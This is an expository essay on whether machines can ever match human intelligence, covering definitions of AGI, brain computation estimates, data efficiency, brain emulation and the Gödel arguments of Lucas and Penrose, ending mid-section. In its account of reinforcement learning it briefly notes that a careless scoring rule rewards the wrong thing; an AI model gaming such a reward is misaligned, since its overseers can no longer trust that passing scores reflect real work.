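# Can machines ever match the human brain? The arguments that they cannot, and the replies

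## What does it mean to say that machines cannot reach human level?

Human-level machine intelligence is machine performance at least equal to people's across nearly all cognitive tasks, such as reading, planning, calculating and diagnosing. It is more commonly called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the phrase to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain. Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper, coined it independently in 2001. AGI is usually contrasted with narrow systems, such as chess programs, which perform well at one task or a small family of tasks.

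Forecasters mostly argue about when AGI will arrive, but some philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists hold that it never will. Some argue that the brain has something no machine can match, others that a machine only returns what people put into it. Both arguments are hard to judge without first settling which people the machine would have to equal, how strongly "cannot" is meant, and what people actually put into a modern machine.

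### Which humans?

Authors who write "human-level" have different humans in mind. Müller and Bostrom's survey of AI researchers, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025, first published in 2016), defines it as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a fairly low bar. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard of a well-educated adult, not the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults. Burnell and colleagues would test a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, then report what share of the sample a system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it.

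Comparing machines with skilled adults sets a higher standard than comparing them with typical adults, since an average lawyer drafts contracts far better than a typical adult does. In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI". As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises it, the scale runs from the 50th percentile of skilled adults ("Competent") through the 90th and 99th to performance above all humans. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models largely drafted and people checked, lists a stricter definition, under which a system must match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

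At the top of the range stands humanity as a whole. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. No human being meets that standard, because the best surgeon is not also the best tax lawyer. (The wording also says "machines", in the plural, so a large enough collection of narrow systems might satisfy it without any one of them being general.)

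Whether machines have reached human level can depend on how that level is defined. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against five types of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels of capability, psychological test batteries and the efficiency of learning new skills did not, and economic definitions gave no answer without data on whether machines were replacing workers. One author did all the scoring, and the systems have since improved, so the particular verdicts deserve little weight. The more durable point is that "better than the average human" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and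 effort. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI is achieved, near or possible to unstated differences in definition. Sarma and colleagues agree only in part, since people who share a definition and look at the same data still disagree widely.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and denies that "human-level" defines anything. He argues that people differ too much to supply a fixed reference point, and that they are not general either, since they fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the same objection to calling human intelligence general. Some problems are beyond any algorithm, so no machine can solve every problem. But no person can either, so proving that machines have this limit does not prove that they cannot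 match people.

Vagueness about "human level" is also less of a problem for a claim of impossibility than for a forecast date. If no machine can ever equal a typical adult across the board, then none can equal the experts or the whole species. But proving that no machine could outdo all of humanity at everything would not prove that none could equal a typical adult, so it is fair to ask what the lowest standard is that any argument for "never" applies to.

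### Three meanings of "cannot"

AGI is *impossible in principle* if logic, mathematics or physics rules it out, whatever the method or budget. It is *unobtainable in practice* if it is possible in principle but nobody could ever find the needed program with the knowledge, data and time that people could feasibly have. It is *out of reach of current methods* if today's techniques will not produce it, though others might.

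The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland claims that human-level machines are impossible in principle. *The Embeddings World and Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reports that he revives an argument by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, that computers are not in the world and so can never have general intelligence. The physicist Roger Penrose reaches a similar conclusion from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. Such claims are hard to defend because they have to cover machines that nobody has yet imagined. In *Will AI Succeed?*, his draft of the "yes" side of a debate book, Rapaport (2022) sets physical limits aside and asks whether cognition is computable, meaning that a Turing machine (Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer) could produce it by following a step-by-step procedure. He holds that only a logical or mathematical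 argument could show that cognition is not computable, and no such argument has been as widely accepted as other proofs of non-computability.

Rapaport illustrates the gap between principle and practice with chess. A perfect way to play exists, and in principle a computer could find it by working through every move and every reply. The full tree of moves would need more space and time than the universe contains, so no computer ever will. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make a practical claim of this kind about AGI, although they call it "mathematically impossible". They argue that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions of a complex system such as the brain, not that its workings would be uncomputable once known. Iris van Rooij and colleagues similarly argue that learning a human-like AI from examples is intractable;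 *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) sets out their theorem and disputes it. In chess, though, computers play superbly using imperfect methods, and human players are imperfect too, so showing that perfect performance of a task is intractable does not show that machines cannot reach human level at it.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) makes the most modest kind of claim. It lists twenty-three constraints on general intelligence, at levels from computation to legal institutions, and argues that progress on one does not carry over to the others. If so, neither further scaling (larger models, more data, more computation) nor any single advance in design could produce AGI by itself. Several advances together still might, and Bakshi allows that designs already under development may resolve some of the constraints.

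Writers slide from the modest claim to the strong ones more often than they argue for the step. Rapaport sets out the usual pattern:

1. Here are the very difficult things that a computer would have to do.
2. Here are the currently known methods for problems like these.
3. None of the methods can do the job.
4. Therefore the job cannot be done.

The argument is invalid as it stands, because it moves from "is not" to "cannot". It needs the further premise that no other methods can exist, and Rapaport sees no reason to believe that. He points out that before Newton and Leibniz invented the calculus, a physicist could have argued in the same way that nobody would ever understand the motion of the planets. His example does not show that the missing method for AGI exists, but it does show that anyone who claims no such method can exist needs to argue for that claim. Either impossibility in principle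 or unobtainability in practice would justify a forecast that machines will never reach human level, whereas the failure of current methods justifies at most a forecast that those methods will not get them there.

### Doing a task and understanding it

A machine could conceivably do everything that people can do without understanding or feeling anything. As *Theory of Cognitive Relativity* (2018) recounts, the philosopher John Searle gave the name "strong AI" to the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands. He attacked that view with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese answers written Chinese questions by following a rule book, and readers outside take the answers for a native speaker's. Searle concludes that following rules is not understanding. Because he assumes the answers are flawless, his argument is about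 whether a machine that performs well also understands, and it does not bear directly on what machines can do.

Some critics make both kinds of claim. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines will never have a will or consciousness. One could accept that and still expect machines to outperform people at every profession. A critic who wants to show that a lack of understanding limits performance also has to claim that some task is impossible without understanding. That is a respectable claim, but it is about tasks, and a machine that did the task without understanding would refute it.

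Burnell and colleagues draw the same distinction when they measure what a system accomplishes rather than how it does so. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) also separates "human-like" intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from "human-level" intelligence, which achieves as much as ours does, and holds that a system can have either without the other.

### What people write and what training sets

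To write a program by hand, a programmer decides what the computer should do in each kind of case and writes that down as instructions. This approach suits noughts and crosses, because every position and every reply fit on a single sheet of paper. It does not suit recognising a cat in a photograph, because the programmer would have to define a picture of a cat in terms of the brightness of thousands of dots, and people who spot cats instantly cannot say how they do it. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words.

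A neural network gets round the difficulty by a different division of labour.

1. People write the general layout: a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns an input, such as the dots of a photograph, into an output, such as "cat" or "not cat". The chain contains many adjustable numbers, in large models billions of them, and at first these are more or less random.
2. People collect training data, the examples from which the system sets those numbers. Here the examples are photographs with the right answers attached.
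3. People write a formula for error and a procedure for reducing it.
4. The computer runs the procedure. It feeds in examples, compares the network's answers with the right ones, works out for each adjustable number which small change would shrink the error, makes the changes, and repeats this a very large number of times.

Landgrebe and Smith give the quantity that the procedure reduces, the average error over n examples:

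$$\hat{R}_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is the right answer, $f(x_i)$ is the network's answer, and $\ell$ measures how far apart the two answers are. A language model's training begins the same way, except that the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is whatever comes next, so nobody has to supply the answers by hand.

People wrote the procedure that produced the cat-recogniser, but they did not write its final numbers or set down how to recognise a cat. Reading the numbers does not reveal a rule the way reading a hand-written program does. Rapaport notes that even the programmers typically do not fully understand the patterns on which such a system bases its behaviour.

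Landgrebe and Smith describe this learning from right answers as the tool that generates all large language models, but developers now commonly add a stage called reinforcement learning. In this stage, the system learns by trial and reward instead of by copying examples. People choose a task and a way of scoring attempts, such as checking whether a piece of software passes its tests. The system makes many attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. Nobody needs to know a right answer in advance, as long as there is a reliable way to score attempts. A careless scoring rule will reward the wrong thing.

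### The two arguments in outline

The argument from the brain runs as follows.

- **B1.** People owe their intelligence to some property of the brain.
- **B2.** No machine can have that property.
- **B3.** Nothing that a machine can have would do the same work.
- **Conclusion.** No machine can reach human level.

Defenders of the argument disagree about which property the brain has and machines lack. Candidates include the brain's processing power, its energy efficiency, and some process that no computer can carry out. The conclusion also depends on B3, which is easy to overlook. Without it, a machine could lack the property and still match the brain, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings.

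The argument from human input looks at the other side of the comparison.

- **H1.** Everything a machine has to work with comes from people, as programs, data and instructions.
- **H2.** A machine cannot get more out of these than people put in.
- **H3.** People cannot put in everything that human-level performance needs.
- **Conclusion.** No machine can reach human level.

H2 comes from a remark that the mathematician Ada Lovelace made in 1843 about Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine. Arguments from tacit knowledge support H3, as do those of Landgrebe and Smith and of van Rooij and colleagues, who doubt that anyone could find the program. Much depends on what "put in" means. A person who cannot explain how she recognises a cat can still label ten thousand photographs for a machine to learn from, and in reinforcement learning the system also learns from its own attempts, which no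 person wrote.

Both arguments are valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. "Cannot" is ambiguous in both, and the conclusion can be no stronger than the weakest premise. If B2 means only that no present machine has the property, the argument's conclusion applies only to present machines.

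## Is the brain too powerful or too efficient for computers to match?

The argument that machines can never match the brain depends on brains having some property that machines cannot get. The most obvious candidate is quantity. A brain has an enormous number of parts and runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb. A child also learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs.

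In *A.I. Gone Awry*, a *Skeptic* magazine article from the mid-2000s, Kassan argued that the brain has too many connections for a computer program to match. He counted about a thousand trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells, in the human cerebral cortex. A program with just one line of code for each synapse would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows. Because software projects fail more often as they grow, he put the chance of completing this one at "effectively zero".

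*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) uses similar counts to estimate how fast a computer would have to be. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than thirty experts. Most of the brain figures in the table are his. The figure for a child's words comes from *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025).

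| Quantity | Human brain | Computer or AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons (signalling cells) | about 100 billion | no agreed counterpart |
| Connections | $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses | billions of adjustable numbers in a large model |
| Speed of the parts | each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second on average | about a billion clock ticks a second |
| Power | about 20 watts | up to 700 watts for one Nvidia H100 chip |
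| Words needed to learn a language | under 100 million | trillions for current language models |

### How many operations a second?

A neuron collects signals from other neurons and, if they add up to enough, fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike runs to the neuron's synapses and pushes the cells on the far side towards firing or away from it. Carlsmith's main estimate counts these events and puts a price on each in FLOP, the arithmetic operations on real numbers that computers do:

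$$\text{FLOP/s} = \text{synapses} \times \text{spikes per second} \times \text{FLOP per spike}$$

His low figures give $10^{14} \times 0.1 \times 1 = 10^{13}$ FLOP/s, and his high figures give $10^{15} \times 1 \times 100 = 10^{17}$. The high estimate is ten thousand times the low one, and all three factors are disputed.

Synapses are hard to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. A count also ignores the differences between them. Kassan thought a model would need at least ten thousand numbers to describe each synapse. The studies Carlsmith cites suggest far fewer, at least for a synapse's strength, which seems to take only a few distinguishable values. One study put the information at a minimum of 4.7 bits, or about 26 levels.

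Researchers infer the firing rate partly from the brain's energy use. Electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells and miss those that rarely fire, so Carlsmith gave most weight to Peter Lennie's 2003 calculation of how many spikes the brain's energy supply could support. Lennie estimated that neurons in the cortex fire an average of 0.16 times per second. At 1.8 times per second, spiking would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Many older estimates assume rates of around 100 per second, which looks much too high. An average rate also leaves out the timing of spikes. If timing matters to the millisecond, a simulation may have to update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike arrives. That would be $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ updates a second, each requiring at least one FLOP.

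The figure of one FLOP per spike assumes that each spike raises or lowers the next cell's voltage by a fixed amount, so a computer only has to add a number to a running total. But real synapses release their chemical messenger only some of the time, and its effect changes over several milliseconds. In a 2010 estimate, Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for that change over time, which is within Carlsmith's upper figure of 100.

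The formula also leaves things out. A model has to work out when each neuron fires, and Carlsmith estimated the computation for that separately. He got the same range, with the top end set by a classic model of the cell membrane that needs about a million FLOP/s per neuron. Learning changes the synapses, and several of the experts he consulted thought that modeling those changes would roughly double the computation required. Other cells and chemicals in the brain also carry signals. He guessed that they add little, since most are slow or imprecise, but he acknowledged that his look at them was cursory.

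Carlsmith concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He gave less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s is needed. These probabilities are his personal judgments, and he suspected that the experts who talked to him leaned towards low numbers. The consensus in an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation was higher, at between $10^{18}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP/s for a faithful copy of a brain.

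Carlsmith also checked his main estimate by starting from what the brain does instead of what it contains. An efficient image classifier needs about $10^9$ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so doing something like this small part of human vision takes about $10^{10}$ FLOP/s. He supposed that fully matching human ability would take a hundred times as much, and that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, which holds perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. Scaling up gives $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ FLOP/s for the whole brain. This agrees with his main estimate but supports it only weakly, since the inputs were, in his words, "very made-up".

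The estimate does not give the minimum computing power needed to match the brain. Carlsmith compares it to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to cross that river, though a better design might use fewer. The estimate also assumes that a powerful enough computer can do the brain's tasks, so it can't be used to argue against someone who denies that the brain is computable.

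Machines already had enough raw speed when he wrote, though. In 2020 a chip costing about 10,000 dollars did around $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku did about $4 \times 10^{17}$, which is above the top of his main range.

### Thirty years of computation

A brain that does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s performs about $10^{24}$ FLOP in its first thirty years (about $9.5 \times 10^8$ seconds). Fugaku, running at full speed, would need about a month to do the same. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends in AI, has estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, some twenty times the brain's total. By 2025, Epoch AI's estimates for the largest training runs had passed $10^{26}$ FLOP.

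We can't conclude from these totals that machines are about to overtake us, or that they have wasted a lifetime's worth of thinking. The brain's total is as uncertain as its speed, and on Carlsmith's main range it could be anything from $10^{22}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP. It also covers thirty years of both learning and using what has been learned, while the machine's total covers only learning. A baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, whereas a network starts with more or less random numbers. Computation also achieves nothing without a suitable program. Training GPT-4 took more computation than Carlsmith's best guess for the brain's thirty years, yet GPT-4 still fell well short of an educated adult at many tasks.

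The comparison weakens the claim that computers lack the raw power to match the brain. Anyone who defends it has to argue that the true figure for the brain is far above Carlsmith's range.

### Can one neuron be as complex as a network?

Some evidence from single cells supports a much higher figure. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts how Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts laid the foundation of artificial neural networks in 1943 by treating each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. Real neurons have branching input fibres called dendrites, which can process signals before anything reaches the cell body.

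In a 2020 preprint, published in 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure how complicated a single neuron is. They took a detailed computer model of one type of cell from the cortex, fed it random inputs at its synapses, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output to the millisecond. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels in each. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, so most of the difficulty came from those receptors.

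Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network needs about $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s. For $10^{11}$ neurons, that comes to $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s, two million times his best guess for the brain. He called the work suggestive and thought processing in the dendrites was probably the largest uncertainty about how much computation it takes to model a neuron's firing.

He had reasons for not simply adopting the number. The team had found a network that works, which need not be the smallest one, and they expected that smaller ones existed. They asked for very precise predictions of both spikes and voltage, and the brain may not depend on such precision. What they imitated was itself a model, so nobody knows how well the result carries over to living cells. Simpler models of dendrites are also cheap. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold-like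 function costs 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs go to ten branches first, each with a function of its own, the cost rises only to 1,120. (If a simulation has to recalculate the branches every millisecond instead of only when spikes arrive, the extra cost can be a hundredfold or more.)

Besides, the computing power needed to imitate something is a poor guide to what that thing can do. For example, predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. To get round this problem, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a living neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, that would be very strong evidence that the simple estimates are too low.

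If the brain does need $10^{21}$ FLOP/s, thirty years of brain activity comes to about $10^{30}$ FLOP, roughly ten thousand times as much as a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. A machine that imitated neurons one at a time would then be a long way off. A machine that did the same tasks by some other method might need far less computation, but we can't estimate how much less from the single-neuron result.

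### Twenty watts

An H100 chip does roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP/s at the low precision common in AI. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, the chip is about as fast as a brain and draws 35 times the power. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs seven cents an hour, far less than anyone's wages. If matching one brain instead takes $10^{21}$ FLOP/s, it would require a million such chips and 700 megawatts, about the output of a large power station. The electricity alone would cost 70,000 dollars an hour, so very few jobs would be worth giving to the machine.

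The brain's efficiency could matter a lot to whether machines with human ability are worth running and how long people must wait for cheaper chips, but it is not evidence that an expensive machine would fail to match human ability.

The brain's 20 watts also count against the sceptic in one respect, because a small energy supply limits how much the brain can do. Landauer's principle, the subject of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. At body temperature the minimum is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so 20 watts allow at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ erasures a second. (Carlsmith cites a published bound of about $2 \times 10^{22}$, which is close enough for this purpose.) Brains probably operate far below this limit. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses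 and cells use between a hundred thousand and a hundred million times the theoretical minimum energy.

A computer might need many FLOP to imitate a physical process that erases very few bits, so Carlsmith did not think the bound was certain to hold. But he thought matching the brain was unlikely to take more FLOP/s than the bound allows.

### A child's hundred million words

Warstadt and colleagues estimate that language models typically train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many words as a child needs. The models still do worse than people on many tests. The biggest now use trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). This data gap is a better objection than the one about electricity, because a developer who has used up the world's good text cannot simply buy more.

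The BabyLM Challenge, held annually since 2023, tests how much of the gap is due to the way people train these models. Teams train a model on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that they may go through the text up to ten times and use as much computation as they like. The first round drew more than thirty entries, and the winners, which used a design called LTG-BERT, scored higher on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words.

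Progress since then has come largely from changes to the training method. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learns by filling in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changes during training. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the 2026 tests, which cover grammar, some knowledge of the world and keeping track of things mentioned in a text. They also check whether the same words are hard for a model and for human readers, and whether the model learns words in the same order as children.

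The competition has spread beyond English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) is the call for papers for its fourth year, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports final entries from 18 teams. The winner of the Chinese language-understanding track scored 60.99, just ahead of another team at 60.75. Without children's scores on the same tests, it is hard to say how much of the gap remains.

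The comparison with children is also rough. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text in the first round resembled what children hear or read, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. The organisers later raised the share to 70%. Ten passes through 100 million words also amount to a billion words of exposure. But a child hears words from people who respond to her, while she looks at and handles the things they are talking about, so a word count understates the information available to her.

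The tests mostly cover language. I would be cautious if they covered reasoning or planning, but for language the first round suggests that part of the gap comes from wasteful training. Developers had little reason to use less text while it was plentiful. The rest of the gap is a real weakness of current methods. Children show that it is possible to learn from much less data, and nobody has yet shown that a machine could not learn the same way.

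### Has anyone copied a brain?

Kassan asked whether anyone had modelled the brain of any animal, however simple. His example was *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, but when Kassan wrote there was still no working computer model of its nervous system. The worm is still one of the better examples for sceptics twenty years after he wrote.

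Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but if a friend asked it about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it had none. By that standard, work up to September 2025 had got this far:

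| Animal | What researchers built | What it reproduced | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Models of the nervous system joined to a simulated body (OpenWorm, BAAIWorm) | Basic crawling; in BAAIWorm, zigzag movement and simple use of the senses | In OpenWorm, learning, steering by chemicals or temperature, and feedback from the body to the neurons |
| Fruit fly | Models of the whole adult brain, based on its wiring diagram | Responses of neurons, and the work of circuits for feeding and grooming | Most of the chemical signalling that alters how circuits behave; routine connection to a simulated body |
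| Mouse | Detailed models of pieces of cortex, with many connections inferred by algorithm | Proof of concept only, nothing like a behaving mouse | A wiring diagram of nearly all the brain, and recordings from all its neurons |

The largest piece of mouse brain anyone had mapped in such detail was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

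Lack of computing speed explains little of this. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple simulation of a whole mouse brain needs about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, which one leading chip can supply. Memory is a tighter limit, since the simulation needs one to two terabytes and the chip holds 288 gigabytes. Data is scarcer still. Nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain, and a wiring diagram does not show how strongly one cell affects another. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring diagram, because neurons also communicate outside their synapses.

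More data might not be enough either. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and change anything. Carlsmith reports that they found interesting structure but could not work out how the chip processes information. Copying a brain requires knowing which details matter, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat that as a central unsolved question.

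Slow progress on brain emulation is weak evidence that the task is impossible, because so few people are working on it. By one estimate, fewer than 500 people in the world work on it directly. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has also fallen, from about 16,500 dollars for the original worm wiring diagram to roughly 100 dollars in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

Nobody can yet emulate a worm, which is good evidence against any forecast that expects AGI soon through copying a brain. It has much less bearing on other routes, since machines already write working software and so can do at least one demanding task without emulating a brain.

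### When would a difference in quantity mean "never"?

Kassan allowed that the program for a brain might be fairly simple, with the complexity in the data, but he called the distinction unimportant. The distinction undermines his argument, because large software projects fail when people make mistakes writing all the lines of code, whereas training sets the numbers in a neural network. By Kassan's count, the cortex was at least 600 billion times as complicated as any artificial network of his day. A network with a hundred billion adjustable numbers, a size developers passed in 2020, brings his ratio down to a hundred million.

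He also objected that nobody could test such a system on every possible input, because the light-sensitive cells of a single eye can register far more patterns than there are particles in the universe. That is true, but we also rely on surgeons without testing them on every possible input.

A quantitative gap between brains and computers normally affects how many resources a machine would need to match the brain, and therefore when that might happen. It could rule out a match altogether if the resources needed exceeded a physical limit. Suppose a machine had to simulate the random behaviour of single molecules in the brain, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 would take $10^{43}$ FLOP/s. Even if each operation erased only one bit, using the minimum energy set by Landauer's principle, the computer would need about $3 \times 10^{22}$ watts. That is more than a hundred thousand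 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so nobody will ever build it. Yet the brain itself runs on 20 watts, which proves that an efficient device with human abilities is physically possible. To conclude that machines cannot match the brain even in principle, the sceptic would also have to claim that only living tissue could be such a device, and the number of synapses in the brain is no evidence for that.

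Data could set a different kind of limit. If every learning method people could ever find needed a million examples of some skill, and the world held only a thousand, no amount of money would help, and AGI would be unobtainable in practice. But children learn from little data, so the sceptic cannot say that learning itself requires so much. The sceptic has to claim that engineers will never find a method that needs as little data as a child does, and the number of words today's models train on cannot prove that.

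If the brain did something that no computer can do at any speed, no number of FLOP would be enough to match it. Estimates like Carlsmith's, which assume that the brain does nothing of the kind, could not then settle whether computers can match it.

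## Does the brain do something that no computer can do?

Roger Penrose and the philosopher J. R. Lucas both argued from a theorem in mathematical logic that people can do something no computer can. Penrose also proposed a physical process in the brain that might be responsible. Their opponents answer that a brain is a physical object, and that a computer can in principle simulate any physical object.

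### What computers provably cannot do

A task is computable if a Turing machine can do it. Alan Turing described this imaginary machine in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. Mathematicians have since tried many other definitions of a step-by-step procedure, and the standard ones all cover the same tasks.

Some well-defined tasks are not computable. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program, run on any given input, will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose there were a program, H, that always got this right.

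1. Write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program as its input.
2. D uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text.
3. D then does the opposite. If H's answer is "stops", D runs for ever, and if the answer is "runs for ever", D stops.
4. Give D its own text. If D stops, H had predicted that it would run for ever. If D runs for ever, H had predicted that it would stop. Either way H was wrong, so no such program can exist.

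This is the kind of proof that Rapaport asks of anyone who claims that cognition is not computable, but it doesn't show that people can solve the halting problem. For example, a simple program can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians tried for more than two centuries to work out whether that program would ever stop, without finding an answer. Anyone who argues that the brain can do something no computer can has to find something uncomputable that people can do.

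### Gödel's theorem

Lucas thought that a result Kurt Gödel published in 1931 showed that the brain can do something no computer can. The result is about formal systems, which consist of starting assumptions, called axioms, and mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. A derivation that follows the rules is a proof. A system is consistent if there is no statement for which both it and its opposite can be proved. Gödel showed that in any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic, some truth about whole numbers cannot be proved.

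1. He gave every statement and every proof in the system a code number. A claim about proofs, such as "this statement has a proof", then becomes a claim about whole numbers.
2. Using the code, he constructed a statement, G, that amounts to "G has no proof in this system".
3. Suppose G did have a proof. The system is strong enough to confirm that a given proof is correct, so it would also contain a proof that G has a proof. That is the opposite of G, so the system would be inconsistent.
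4. Therefore, if the system is consistent, G has no proof in it. Since that is what G states, G is true.

Steps 1 to 4 show only that G is true *if* the system is consistent. A mathematician can prove that conditional statement inside the system by the same reasoning. If the system also contained a proof of its own consistency, the two together would give a proof of G, which is impossible if the system is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind contains a proof of its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

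### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines.

- **L1.** A machine has a finite number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions. Someone could write these down as rules and axioms, so whatever the machine can assert about arithmetic corresponds to what is provable in some formal system.
- **L2.** If that system is consistent and can handle simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which is true but which the machine cannot produce.
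- **L3.** A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
- **Conclusion.** For any machine, there is something that a mind can do and the machine can't.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms. Lucas replied that this makes a different machine, which has a Gödel sentence of its own. The same is true of a machine with a rule for adding Gödel sentences endlessly, because Gödel's method also works on the enlarged system. He didn't think randomness would help either, because a machine that chooses at random among valid steps still reaches only what its rules allow, and one that takes invalid steps is a poor imitation of a reasoner.

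Turing (1950) had already answered an argument of this kind. He worked from his own theorem, which shows that any question-answering machine will get some questions wrong or never answer them. Lucas later acknowledged, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect* (2003), that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies more directly to machines. Turing objected that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, so they have little reason to feel superior when a machine does, and that someone who outwits one machine has not outwitted all machines at once.

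Lucas thought the last point irrelevant. He saw the dispute as like a game in which the opponent first names a machine that is supposed to equal the mind, and Lucas then has to find a fault in that one machine. This is a fair answer, because anyone who believes a mind is a machine must believe it is some particular machine. Turing's complaint about the lack of proof is harder to answer, because it applies directly to L3.

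Whiteley's *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a short reply to Lucas, compared the argument to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". Whiteley's counterexample, as given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can say so. Few people would conclude from this that everyone else has a mental power that Lucas lacks.

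### Do people know that their own reasoning is consistent?

A person can see that the Gödel sentence for her own reasoning is true only if she knows that her reasoning is consistent. It is not enough to prove that the sentence is true if her reasoning is consistent, because a machine can prove that too. Lucas recognised the problem and reported the philosopher Hilary Putnam's suggestion that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could prove its Gödel sentence along with every other sentence.

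Lucas replied that people contradict themselves by mistake, not as a policy, and withdraw one of the two statements when they notice, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He also argued that a mind may assert its own consistency on informal grounds, because thought would be impossible without that assumption.

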